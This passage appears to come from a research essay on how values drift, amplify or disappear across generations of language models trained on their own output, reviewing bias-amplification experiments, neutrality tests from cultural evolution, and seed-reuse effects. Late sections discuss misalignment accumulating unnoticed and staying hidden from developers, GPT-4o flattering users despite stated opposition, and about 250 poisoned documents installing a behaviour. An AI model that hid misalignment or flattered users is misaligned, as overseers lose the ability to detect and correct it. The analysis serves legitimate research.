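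They attribute this to the reward depending only on the final answer. They prove that fine-tuning on fixed examples limits how far a model can move from human language, while this kind of reinforcement learning sets no such limit. The experiment is weaker evidence that the runs went in different directions, because outside models also found the Llama and Gemma reasoning harder to follow. Some of it may have been hard for any reader.

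In the same runs, accuracy, which the reward measured, varied little across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for Llama and 1 point for Gemma and Qwen. Similar training can thus make models alike in a rewarded trait while an unrewarded one varies by chance. By analogy, developers who all reward polite refusals of dangerous requests should get similar refusals, but their models' views on questions that no judge scores could depend on the seed. Nobody has shown this for values at the scale of leading models.

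### Common source or common pull?

Models from different developers agree too broadly for isolated drift to explain, but that hypothesis is easy to reject because no major developer works in isolation. Agreement among ten models is also weaker evidence than it seems if they all learned from the same text. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If ten societies got the same custom from one neighbour, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about its cause.

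Shared training text probably explains most of the agreement between models about broad values. Pretraining uses so much text that sampling accidents barely affect common attitudes, so developers who draw on overlapping collections should start with similar models. We would therefore expect the match that Huang and colleagues found between models and the human average, even without movement toward an attractor.

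In Kirgis's data, more capable models from almost every developer lie further from the human ratings, which human text alone does not so easily explain. Something seems to push them in the same direction. It could be attraction, if larger models generalise from moral language in a similar way, selection, if developers' judges reward similar answers, or migration, if many developers train on output from the same few popular models. With migration, the shared direction might have begun as an accident in one of those models. Kirgis's data cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

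The differences between developers are evidence against a single strong attractor. A pull that closes 10% of the gap per generation would halve any difference in about seven generations, unless each developer's own training kept restoring it. That training may do so, because developers write different specifications and use different judges. A weak common pull combined with stronger pulls specific to each developer would produce both the shared direction and the clusters that Kirgis found.

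Better evidence for attraction would come from lineages that share no data, start with different values and still end up with the same ones. None of these comparisons across developers meets that standard. The nearest case is Guo and colleagues' pair of lineages, which started from different texts and converged, but only in sentence structure, not values, and the two shared a base model.

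## Which values are amplified and which are lost?

Even if models from every developer came to hold the same values, we would still need to know which values had spread and which had disappeared. Neutral drift predicts little about this because it doesn't change a value's average share across many lineages.

Under neutral drift, a value that starts at 10% has a 10% chance of eventually taking over a given lineage. It also has about a 50% chance of reaching 20% before it disappears, because doubling in half the lineages and disappearing from the rest keeps its average share at 10%. With 100 independent answers per generation, its share rises in the next generation 42% of the time. A single rise, or even a doubling, is therefore weak evidence that anything favours the value.

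Selection and guided variation both make a favoured value more common on average, but selection works fastest at intermediate frequencies and is slow while the value is rare. At a strength of 0.1, selection by direct bias takes about 40 generations to bring a value from 2% to 50%, while guided variation takes seven. If the value starts at 0.1%, direct bias takes about 72 generations and guided variation still takes seven.

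A rare value can also disappear before selection has much effect. With 100 answers per generation, a value found in 2% of them with a 10% advantage dies out about two-thirds of the time. If a rare value spreads quickly, the cause is therefore more likely to be guided variation or an unusually strong judge.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a jump of this kind within one generation. It reports that models fine-tuned on narrow, harmless-looking material with a political slant gave extreme answers on other subjects. A model trained on right-leaning economic content attributed most racial inequality to differences in skills and preferences, and its left-leaning counterpart was open to political violence. Data about musical taste had a similar effect. Selection among the training answers can't explain this, because those answers dealt with different subjects. However,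 the most extreme replies came from leading questions, so they show that the models could give such answers, but not how often they would.

### Political slant in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked political slant across successive generations of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They made generation 0 by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from outlets rated left, centre and right. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the original articles. The next generation trained on those continuations, and so on up to generation 10. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the slant of each generated article.

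| Model | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0, after the balanced real articles | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, after model-written articles only (the peak) | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with 10% of the real articles in every round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier data kept | 42.7% |

The share of centre articles stayed near 35% throughout the model-written rounds. Subtracting the other shares from the total implies that left-leaning articles, the rarest kind, fell from about a tenth to almost none as the share of right-leaning articles grew.

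The share rose by 14 percentage points over six generations, which rules out the simplest kind of drift. If each generation had been a random sample of 1,518 independent articles, the standard deviation of the change would have been about 3 points. But Wang and colleagues ran only one lineage per condition, so we don't know how much another random seed in training would have changed the result.

The first step is odd in a different way, because GPT-2 started at 47% right-leaning and rose to 54% after training on data that were 33% right-leaning. A learner that compromises between its prior and its data should have landed between 33% and 47%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weight changes that best fit the articles may also strengthen the parts of the network that carry the slant, even when the articles are balanced.

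The rightward shift does not seem to depend on the model always choosing the likeliest next token, which exaggerates whatever is already common. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also tried two other ways of generating text, and the shift appeared with all three. That version also simulates amplification without sampling error. In each round, the researchers re-estimated a distribution from its own output, giving extra weight to the outcomes that a biased starting model favoured. The estimate stayed put without these weights, but with them it moved steadily toward the biased mean, which in our terms is guided variation.

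The later generations are weaker evidence than the early ones. By generation 10 the text was largely incoherent, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably. Wang and colleagues argue that the slant and the loss of quality have separate causes, because each was linked to mostly different neurons. Of GPT-2's 9,216 output neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the slant and 1,033 had weights that changed along with quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes.

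Keeping real articles in the training data lowered the right-leaning share, but real data pull a lineage toward their own mixture, which may not be balanced. In a second experiment, all the starting articles came from centre outlets. The share of centre articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even though the researchers kept real articles in every round. They call this amplification, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because the share was still approaching the 100% in the starting articles.

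### Amplification, reduction and reversal from one attractor

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) started lineages from five mixes of left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators, ranging from all left to all right. Starting from different political positions makes an attractor easier to detect. In each of 20 generations, they picked one of four small base models at random, fine-tuned it on posts from a growing pool, and added the model's own posts to the pool. They repeated every lineage with five random seeds and used a larger model to rate the political lean of the generated posts.

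Depending on the starting mixture, strong leanings in either direction weakened, a moderate left leaning grew stronger, or a moderate right leaning turned into a left one. Kovač and colleagues describe these as three regimes, but one attractor slightly left of centre could produce all three. Suppose lean runs from −100 (far left) to +100 (far right), the attractor is at −20, and each lineage covers half the distance to it. Lineages that start at +80 and −80 would then end at +30 and −50, one that starts at −10 would end at −15, and one that starts at +10 would end at −5.

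| Start | End | What an observer would report |
|---|---|---|
| −80 | −50 | reduction |
| −10 | −15 | amplification |
| +10 | −5 | reversal |
| +80 | +30 | reduction |

Recursive training made very left-wing and very right-wing tweets rarer, although the second lineage alone might suggest that it makes models more extreme. Neutral tweets became more common, and the shares of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same. The average can therefore move left even as the most left-wing positions become rarer.

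GPT-2 moved right and the newer models moved slightly left, but the experiments used different data and measures, and neither shows that language models in general move left or right. One round of training can also reverse a model's leaning. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B was more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, and remained so after further training on Wikipedia's political text. Training on political text from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, made it more receptive to right-leaning users instead.

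The starting data also affect how much quality and variety text loses over the generations. Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 more lineages from 800 clusters of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Text with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more of both, while a wider range of meanings and higher starting quality tended to reduce the loss. When models trained on all three sources together, changes in each kind of text depended mostly on the human data of that kind. Only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed from one source to another. If values change the same way, a model's stance could shift in one style of writing but not in another.

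### Gender stereotypes over repeated rounds

Two later experiments tracked gender stereotypes instead of politics. In the first, reported in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025), a small Gemma model wrote new instructions from old ones for three steps, without retraining. On an embedding-based measure of bias, the least stereotyped starting set rose from 0.080 to 0.109 and the most stereotyped fell from 0.273 to 0.203, which roughly halved the gap. An attractor would produce this pattern, amplifying a weak bias and reducing a strong one.

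The researchers' estimate of an end point between 0.11 and 0.13 is premature, because one set was still at 0.203. The results also depend on the measure. For a third set, with moderate stereotyping, the embedding score fell by 26%, while a count of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs rose by 24%.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies that it had completed from their opening words. Their main measure is the gap between how often the model recognises men's professions and how often it recognises women's. The gap grew from 13.2 to 19.4, and several professions moved further in the direction they already leaned, such as nurses toward women and professors toward men. Under neutral drift, we would expect about as many to move back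 toward equality.

When each round restarted from the same model instead of continuing, the gap ended at 17.9. It also jumped by several points from one round to the next, so the difference between 17.9 and 19.4 may mean little. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. With continued training, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen to 25%, the level of guessing among four options, so a bias can evidently shrink because the model is breaking down.

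### Which values disappear

Under drift, a value's content doesn't affect its survival, and rare values disappear first. The rarest slant did disappear in GPT-2, but another slant rose steadily, which suggests that drift was not the main cause.

Attraction can remove a value no matter how common it is. Suppose 90% of a model's answers express a value, and each generation closes 10% of the gap to an attractor at zero. The share falls below 10% after 21 generations and below 1% after 43. Under drift, the same value has a 10% chance of ever disappearing. If a judge instead has a direct bias of 0.1 against the value, the share takes about 44 generations to fall to 10%, because the alternatives start out rare and so spread slowly at first.

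Even a weak conformist bias greatly reduces a minority value's chance of taking over. With 100 answers per generation, a value that starts in 10% of answers takes over in one lineage in ten under neutral drift, but in only about one in 200 with a conformist bias of 0.1.

Some common filters remove rare variants. When Le retrained OPT-125m only on the half of its own text to which it assigned the highest probability, 5% of the original rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A developer who filters for "natural-sounding" answers could remove unusual stances in the same way, even if the filter doesn't evaluate stances.

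Le also tested the opposite filter, which favoured text with rare words, in a simpler word-counting model trained on Darwin. With this filter, 56% of the rare words survived instead of 20%, but the model became much worse at predicting human text. The filter had also kept the errors around the rare words.

### How a lost value can return

Whether a value returns after vanishing from the training answers depends mainly on the learner's prior. The earlier learner's prior is worth two imaginary answers, one for the value and one against. If none of its 98 training answers expresses the value, it still expresses the value 1% of the time, and the next sample of 98 has a 63% chance of including it. If the prior is instead worth one imaginary answer in total, with only a hundredth of that answer for the value, the chance that the next sample includes the value falls to about 1%, and the value would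 be absent for around 100 generations on average.

If sampling or selection removes a value that the prior doesn't support, the value can return only from an outside source, such as human text, an older model's weights or another lineage. If a judge still rejects the value, that source has to keep supplying it.

Gilestro proves that training on the average output of several parent models preserves a very rare item no better than training on one parent picked at random. Suppose one of five models expresses a value in 0.1% of its answers and the others never do. If a new model learns from 100 answers, the chance that the value appears in them is about 2% with either method, because a random parent is the right one only a fifth of the time, and mixing all five makes the value five times rarer. Taking each item from the parent that has it most strongly does help, but someone has to judge which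 parent that is.

In Gilestro's simulation, once a population had adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference, it never recovered the lost items, whatever real data it received afterwards. A developer who wants to preserve a value therefore has to act while some copy of it survives.

### How much real data does a lineage need?

Suppose each generation trains on n answers from its predecessor and m fresh samples from a source that never changes, such as an archive of human writing. Gilestro shows that variety settles at

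H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²),

where H* is the variety of the source. When m is much smaller than n, this reduces to the approximation used earlier for lineages that share data:

H ≈ H* × 2m/(2m + 1).

The effect depends on the number of real samples rather than their share of the training data, because the number of inherited answers no longer affects it.

This follows from tracing two of a model's answers back through the generations. In each generation, there is about a 1/n chance that both came from the same training answer, which makes them identical. There is also about a 2m/n chance that one of them came from a fresh real sample, in which case they differ as often as two samples from the source do. Enlarging the training set makes both events rarer by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is likely to come first. The fresh sample comes first with probability 2m/(2m +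 1).

With m = 1, a lineage keeps two-thirds of the source's variety. With m = 10, it keeps 20/21, or about 95%, whether it inherits 200 answers per generation or 10,000. Variety rises smoothly with m and never quite reaches the source's level, so there is no threshold above which a lineage is safe. These are long-run figures. A lineage with 10,000 answers per generation would take hundreds of generations to settle, and over the first few it would keep nearly all its variety even without real data.

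The amount of real data that preserves 95% of overall variety does almost nothing to preserve the rarest values. If a value appears in one real sample in 10,000, a batch of ten has only a 0.1% chance of including it. A batch of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000 real samples in every generation. Even if a batch includes one copy of the value, the value can disappear when the next model learns from a sample of the current model's answers.

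A given amount of real data preserves more rare items when the samples are on the right topic. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and found that real data aimed at one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten kept 7%. Copying also helps, because it carries forward what earlier batches supplied. In Le's word-counting lineages trained on Darwin, 10% fresh text by itself contained only 15% of the rare words, but the lineage as a whole kept 49%.

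The absolute number of examples matters for unwanted values too. Gilestro cites evidence that about 250 documents are enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest are trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest. A developer can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a small number of bad examples.

### When the learner is biased

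Gilestro's formula assumes that models copy faithfully, but some networks sharpen or smooth what they copy. The sharpening image network needed about 10% real data to keep all thirty kinds of digit, roughly twice the share the exact model needed to keep 95% of its variety. One of the smoothing networks kept matching the real distribution more closely as Gilestro raised the share of real data to 40%, whereas variety in the exact model levelled off after a few percent.

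A bias toward a particular value changes the rule more fundamentally, because the share of real data matters again. Suppose 20% of human answers express a value, and each new model moves 10% of the way from the percentage in its training data toward an attractor at 80%. The table shows the percentage at which the value settles if every generation trains on 10,000 answers.

| Real answers per generation | Where the value settles |
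|---|---|
| 10 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 5,000 | 31% |

Ten real answers are enough to hold off most of the effect of drift, but they barely resist the attractor.

An experiment on writing style supports the same conclusion. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight small models for five generations on a shared pool of 2,100 texts that the models had written. (They use "drift" in the broad sense.) When all eight contributed equally, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand, and the models all changed in nearly the same direction. When fresh human text filled a quarter of the pool, the models ended about 0.7 generations behind an otherwise similar run, and when it filled half, they ended 1.7 generations behind. In both cases they were still changing in the same direction.

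A quarter of that pool is 525 human texts per generation. By Gilestro's formula, that many would preserve 99.9% of the source's variety against drift, so the formula is a poor guide where every model changes the text in the same direction.

### Predictions for common and rare values

The table assumes that nothing enters from outside except where it says so. "Common" means about 80% of answers and "rare" about 2%.

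| Process | Common value | Rare value | After the value disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Average unchanged; takes over about 80% of lineages and disappears from the rest | Average unchanged; disappears from about 98% of lineages and takes over the rest | Stays absent without an outside source |
| Attraction toward a high share | Moves to the attractor's share, which may be lower than 80% | Rises at once, and fastest when rarest | Returns without outside help |
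| Attraction toward zero | Falls from the first generation, however common it is | Falls, and samples soon miss it | An outside source can restore it, but only to a low share unless that source is large |
| Direct bias for the value | Rises toward 100%, more slowly as it gets close | Rises slowly, and may disappear by chance first | Stays absent until an outside source supplies it, then can spread |
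| Direct bias against the value | Falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again | Falls toward zero and disappears sooner than under drift | Needs an outside source that keeps supplying it |
| Conformist bias | Rises toward 100%, whatever its content | Falls toward zero and disappears sooner than under drift | A few outside copies disappear again; it needs enough to become the majority |

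## How can drift be told from attraction in a record of model generations?

Drift, attraction and selection would produce different patterns across a hundred lineages, but a developer usually has the record of only one. Researchers who study culture have the same problem, since a language such as English has only one history. They use several tests of neutrality to judge whether random copying alone could have produced the record they have.

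### Popularity and turnover

The oldest tests compare the numbers of common and rare variants with what neutral copying would produce. Their results depend heavily on which statistic is used. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts that Bentley and colleagues had judged a set of Neolithic pottery compatible with drift, but Shennan and Wilkinson applied different statistics to it and found a preference for novelty in its later phase.

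*Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (O'Dwyer and Kandler, 2017) shows that analyzing only the most popular variants can lead researchers to infer the wrong process. When rare variants were included, a bias against new variants could reproduce the whole distribution in the paper's Australian data. A survey that records only a model's usual answers would have the same weakness.

Turnover tests use more of the history. They count how many new entries, z, appear in a list of the y most popular variants from one period to the next, and fit the curve

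z = A y^x,

where A depends on population size. Simulations of neutral copying give an x of about 0.86, so a top 100 should gain about seven times as many new entries as a top 10. Conformity keeps the very top of the list stable and raises x, while a taste for novelty lowers it.

*Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* (Youngblood, 2019) applied this test to 38,500 occasions on which musicians reused a drum break from an older recording. The exponent was 1.13, which suggests conformity. However, the record covered only 32 years, and the method can overestimate the exponent when there are fewer than 40 time points. AI developers have far fewer than 40 releases.

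### The frequency increment test

A more direct method is to follow one variant's share over time. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013) introduced the frequency increment test for genetic data. It rescales each change in share as

Y = (v′ − v) / √(2v(1 − v)T),

where v is the share at one measurement, v′ is the share at the next, and T is the time between them. Drift causes larger changes near 50% and over longer intervals, and the division corrects for both. Under drift, the values of Y should then average zero and all have about the same spread. An ordinary t-test checks whether their average is too far from zero to be an accident.

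The table applies the test to three invented records of a value across six successive releases. All three start at 30% and end at 55%. The p-value is the probability that drift would produce a result at least this extreme.

| Record | Share in each release | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 30, 35, 38, 46, 49, 55 | 0.006 |
| Uneven rise | 30, 37, 34, 46, 43, 55 | 0.21 |
| One jump | 30, 31, 29, 55, 54, 55 | 0.40 |

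By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the steady rise rules out drift. The jump gets the highest p-value even though it looks the least like an accident. The test estimates the amount of chance variation from the record itself, so one enormous step makes the whole record look noisy. (A separate check that the values of Y follow a bell curve would probably flag this record as unsuitable.)

*Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. Six verbs had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about two such results, so roughly two of the six may be false alarms. Four of the six were becoming irregular, including "dive", whose past tense "dove" spread as cars made "drove" more common.

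For most of the other verbs, drift was enough to explain the record, though this doesn't rule out selection. Newberry and colleagues think selection probably favours "knit" over "knitted", but too weakly to distinguish from chance variation. They also found that drift is stronger in rare verbs, as the Wright-Fisher model predicts for variants with fewer copies.

Newberry and colleagues' analysis of the word "do" suggests that selection can follow drift. English speakers once asked "Say they?" and later "Do they say?" The researchers could not rule out drift in questions, but they could in negative statements and commands, where "do" spread later. They suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. If a model's values are similarly linked, a chance change in one kind of answer could start a directional change in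 another.

### How grouping changes the result

A verb may not occur every year, so researchers have to group the years to calculate shares. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) reran the analysis with 13 ways of grouping. In most of them, between three and seven verbs showed selection, which supports the conclusion that drift can explain most of the changes. But the verbs that did so varied with the grouping. "Sneak" showed selection in almost every grouping that gave each group roughly the same number of words, but in none that gave each group the same number of years.

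For example, if we average neighbouring releases in pairs in the table's uneven record, the six shares become 33.5, 40 and 49, and the p-value falls from 0.21 to 0.09 without any new information. Anyone analysing a developer's record faces similar choices, such as whether to count minor updates as releases.

Karjus and colleagues also simulated histories with known amounts of selection. When there was no selection, grouping the data into periods produced more false alarms. When selection was strong, grouping a 200-step history into ten periods could hide it in over 90% of cases, because the whole change fell within a few periods. Selection can also be missed when a record covers only part of a change. In one artificial example, the test rejected drift on the full record (p = 0.02) but not on either half. If a value rises under one policy and falls under the next, the two movements cancel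 out and the result will look like drift.

### Fitting rival models to the same record

Researchers can fit several models to one record and compare how well each explains it, instead of testing drift alone. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, did this for the same 36 verbs. They found the population size and selection strength that made each record most probable under the Wright-Fisher model, then repeated the fit with selection set to zero. They made the same comparison on 1,000 simulated drift histories for each record to judge whether selection improved the fit by more than chance would.

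This method found clear selection in ten verbs under all three groupings. Only three of them, "light", "wake" and "smell", were among Newberry and colleagues' six. The ten also included "burn" and "spill", which Newberry and colleagues had given as examples of verbs that drift could explain. The newer method is probably more reliable, because it avoids the assumption of bell-shaped changes, which failed in 28% of the older test's results. Still, the results of two careful studies differed for many of the same verbs, even with two centuries of data.

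A comparison that rules out drift may not identify the cause. Fay, Tamariz and colleagues (2014), in *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection*, fitted models to data from an experiment in which groups of eight people invented drawings for concepts such as "soap opera". Of 64 records, 28% were consistent with drift and 72% showed some bias. But in 19% of all the records, the researchers could not tell whether people were biased by a drawing's content or by whose drawing it was.

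Youngblood also compared neutral copying, conformity and a taste for novelty, using a classifier trained on 150,000 simulated histories. The classifier put the probability of conformity at 89%, although only 436 of its 1,000 decision trees voted for conformity and 390 voted for neutral copying. The estimated conformity bias was weak, and some artists reportedly avoided popular drum breaks on purpose.

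### Why different processes leave the same pattern

Different mixes of individual behaviour can produce the same shares of each variant in a population. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out that conformists and novelty-seekers in one population can cancel each other out, so that copying looks neutral although hardly anyone copies neutrally. Similarly, a developer's record could look neutral if one judge favours cautious answers and another favours bold ones.

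An S-shaped relation between a behaviour's popularity and the chance of copying it can arise without conformist bias, according to *Bugs and features. A reply to Smaldino et al. (2017)*, although researchers often treat it as a sign of conformity. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) used simulations to study what population-level patterns can reveal about individual-level processes. They suggested that researchers try to rule out unlikely processes instead of naming the single process responsible, and Karjus and colleagues endorse this approach.

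### Why five or six releases are too few

Drift is about equally likely to raise or lower a value whose frequency is near 50%. Over six releases, the chance that all five changes go in the same direction is therefore 2/32, or about 6%. Over five releases, it is 12.5%. A developer who tracks 50 such values over six releases should expect about three of them to move steadily in one direction by drift alone.

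A real push is also easy to miss. Suppose chance typically moves a value by 5 percentage points per release, and a push adds 2.5 points each time. Over five steps, the push adds 12.5 points, while chance typically adds or subtracts about 11. The t-test would detect this push only about 14% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 34 steps, or eight and a half years at one release every three months. Guerrero Montero (2024) similarly found, in the doctoral thesis *Stochastic Evolutionary Modelling of Language Change and Applications to Historical Data*, that the smallest change in selection the fitting method can detect shrinks roughly with the square root of the record's length, so detecting a change half as large takes a record four times as long.

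Attraction is even harder to tell from drift once a lineage has reached its attractor, because the lineage no longer shows a trend. The evidence would have to come from its fluctuations, which accumulate under drift but stay within a limited range under attraction. Any six numbers cluster around their own average, though, so a short stretch of drift can look like repeated returns to a fixed point. Measurement error makes this mistake more likely, because a release that scores too high by luck will usually be followed by one that scores lower.

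### Testing with replicate lineages

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by creating the history themselves in an experiment. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022), in *Drift as a Driver of Language Change*, taught 400 people a small invented language with two nouns and two plural endings. They varied drift by showing one noun 18 times and the other 6 times. They varied selection by showing some people both endings equally often and others one ending five times as often as the other. Varying the two separately let them estimate the effect of each. Their results suggest that drift alone can explain why people were more likely to settle on a single ending for the rarer noun.

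An experiment on AI values could follow the same plan. Researchers would start lineages with a value at several initial shares and run many replicates from each, with new random seeds for generating answers and for training. They would keep everything else fixed, then change the sample size and the judge one at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Drift alone | Attraction alone | Selection by a judge alone |
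|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% | Each group's average stays where it began | The averages approach one another | The averages all move in the judge's direction |
| Train on 10,000 answers instead of 100 | Replicates spread out about a tenth as much | The averages still move, perhaps more slowly because the prior counts for less | The averages move as before |
| Replace the judge with a random choice | No change | No change | The averages stop moving |

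If there are several attractors, only replicates with the same starting point would reliably end up in the same place. If replicates still spread out when each generation trains on 10,000 answers, the remaining variation probably comes from the training runs themselves.

Suppose each group has 20 lineages that start at 30% and learn from 100 answers per generation. After ten generations of drift, the standard deviation would be 14 points for a single lineage but only about 3 points for the average of all 20. A weak attractor at 80% that closes 2% of the gap per generation would raise the average by 9 points over the same period. That rise is less than one standard deviation for a single lineage but about three for the group average.

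This design takes 200 training runs per condition, which is realistic for small models but not for the largest. Kovač and colleagues' political lineages, with five starting mixtures and five seeds each, come fairly close to it. For a large model, a developer could at least retrain one generation a few times to estimate the noise. If identical runs differ by about 2 points, a jump of 26 points between releases is not due to chance, whatever the result of the frequency increment test.

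### Reused random seeds

Replicates are independent only if they use independent random numbers. A *seed* is a number that determines which random numbers a program uses, and researchers often fix it so that others can reproduce their results. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that fixing the seed can turn sampling noise into a consistent push.

vLLM, the program that ran the language models, chooses each token by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary, dividing each token's probability by its number, and taking the token with the highest result. If a whole batch of prompts shares one seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same position in the text. A token with a small number is then more likely to be chosen in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on these texts makes the token more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, the same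 random numbers favor it again.

Liu and Han tested four ways of setting seeds. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 texts generated by its predecessor. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after three generations. That share started at 98% or more in every case.

| Same random numbers for every prompt? | Same numbers in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
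|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 96% | 98% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 100% |

Variety fell rapidly only with both kinds of repetition. In the StableLM-2 lineage, the phrase at the core of the repeated text first appeared in only two of the first generation's texts. It appeared in none of the prompts and in none of the first-generation texts that Liu and Han drew with independent seeds. Within three more generations, one phrase appeared in every text they examined. When they gave each prompt its own seed again, the phrase still appeared in 46% of the same model's texts, so training had encoded it in the weights.

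A simplified model in the paper gives the mathematics. If a token has probability p and its random number is x, it wins in a share

w = e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

of the texts, averaged over the other tokens' numbers. The average of w over all possible values of x is p, which is why fresh random numbers cause only drift. But suppose p is 20%, x is 0.1, and each new model fully adopts the share in its training data. Repeating the same x takes the token from 20% to 67%, then 95%, then over 99%. With an x of 1, it falls to 2% and then practically to zero.

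Someone who reran such a lineage with the same seed would see the same phrases again and could easily mistake them for an attractor in the model. In a sense they are one, but the seed is the factor of attraction, and changing the seed removes the attractor or moves it. The same could happen with a value that a model expresses in one word. If someone asks a model the same yes-or-no question a hundred times with the same seed, all hundred answers will be identical, so the effective sample size is one.

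Liu and Han also found the same seed setting in a published study that fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on its own output. Three quarters of the texts that study released for one round were copies that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not know how much this affected the study's results. Their own tests used small models, mostly with one lineage per condition, and the rapid loss did not occur at a temperature of 0.7. They also measured phrases, not values. Even so, giving every request its own seed is an easy precaution.

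### Can random changes add up to misalignment?

A reused seed gives random changes a direction by accident. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal considered a more general reason that random changes might lead in a bad direction. They argue that an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend, is in a rather specific state. If there are many more ways to be misaligned than aligned, a long series of random modifications will tend to lead out of that state. Imperfect checks would slow this down but might not stop it.

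Neutral drift would not produce what has been called "alignment drift", because it leaves a value's expected share unchanged. The argument requires changes to be more likely in one direction than the other, as with unequal mutation rates. Suppose each modification has a 1% chance of making an aligned model misaligned and a 0.01% chance of making a misaligned model aligned. About half of all lineages would be misaligned after 70 modifications, and 99% in the long run. Misalignment is then an attractor in the statistical sense, although nothing selects for it. The result depends entirely on the two rates, which nobody has measured.

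Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the strong objection that developers would notice and correct most misaligned models, so the misalignment would have to stay hidden, which is also a very specific state. They add that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning is mostly benign, though DeepSeek did not train it to be harmless or honest. Most observed misalignment looks like a character from the pretraining text or a habit that training rewarded, not an accumulation of accidents. In their small experiment, one model hardly changed, while another became more misaligned and then less so. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably wrong for current models, or will not matter in practice, but could become more plausible for more capable ones.

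### Evidence from released models

Researchers seldom test successive releases on the same value questions under the same conditions, so there is little direct evidence about real model lineages. The differences that Zhang and colleagues found between releases in one model family could come from drift or from changes in training.

In late 2025, a researcher informally tested whether friendliness is an attractor for language models. The researcher asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI whether they would want to be modified to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as "honest" or "deceptive". All of them opposed becoming more dishonest or harmful. The researcher also scored how desirable each trait was for safety and compared those scores with the models' answers. The correlation was about 0.6 to 0.7 for Anthropic's models but only 0.04, no different from chance,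 for xAI's Grok 4.1. It rose from 0.62 to 0.72 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, but was lower for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 than for the smaller GPT-5-Mini.

The researcher concluded that most developers train for friendliness and that it is not an attractor models reach without that training. Like the earlier comparisons across developers, the test is evidence against a strong shared attractor, but xAI may have trained its models away from a weaker one. Replicate lineages could show whether a weaker attractor exists if no judge limited how they changed, but a comparison of finished models can't.

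Self-reports are also a poor measure of what models do. GPT-4o said it opposed becoming more manipulative or sycophantic, yet it was widely criticised for flattering its users. Models may also react to whether a word sounds nice. Correcting for this reduced the correlation by 31% to 77% in the models outside the Grok family and made it negative in all the Grok models. One person scored the traits and counted obedience to human control as part of alignment, so someone who valued independence more might have ranked the models differently.

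### Why designed behaviour persists

A value can stay the same from release to release without an attractor or a large sample. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives several reasons why a behaviour may persist long after developers chose it. New models can inherit it through synthetic data or pick it up from what people write online about named models such as Claude. To change a specification, a developer also has to consult many teams again, rebuild training data, and give up a behaviour whose faults are well known from billions of conversations.

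Users and other companies add to the pressure. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o because people were attached to its manner. Software built on a model may assume that the model will refuse certain requests, so changing what it refuses could force many businesses to add their own safeguards. If the public expects models to be politically impartial, a company that abandoned impartiality would face protests and might lose customers.

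These are arguments, not measurements, and Forethought is unsure how strong each effect is. It expects direct inheritance to be easy to overcome for narrow, visible behaviours and harder for general attitudes. But together, these effects could also explain a stable record. A developer could test whether the stability comes from the models or from the company by removing the behaviour from the training data, no longer correcting it, and seeing whether it returns.

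### Deliberate redesign

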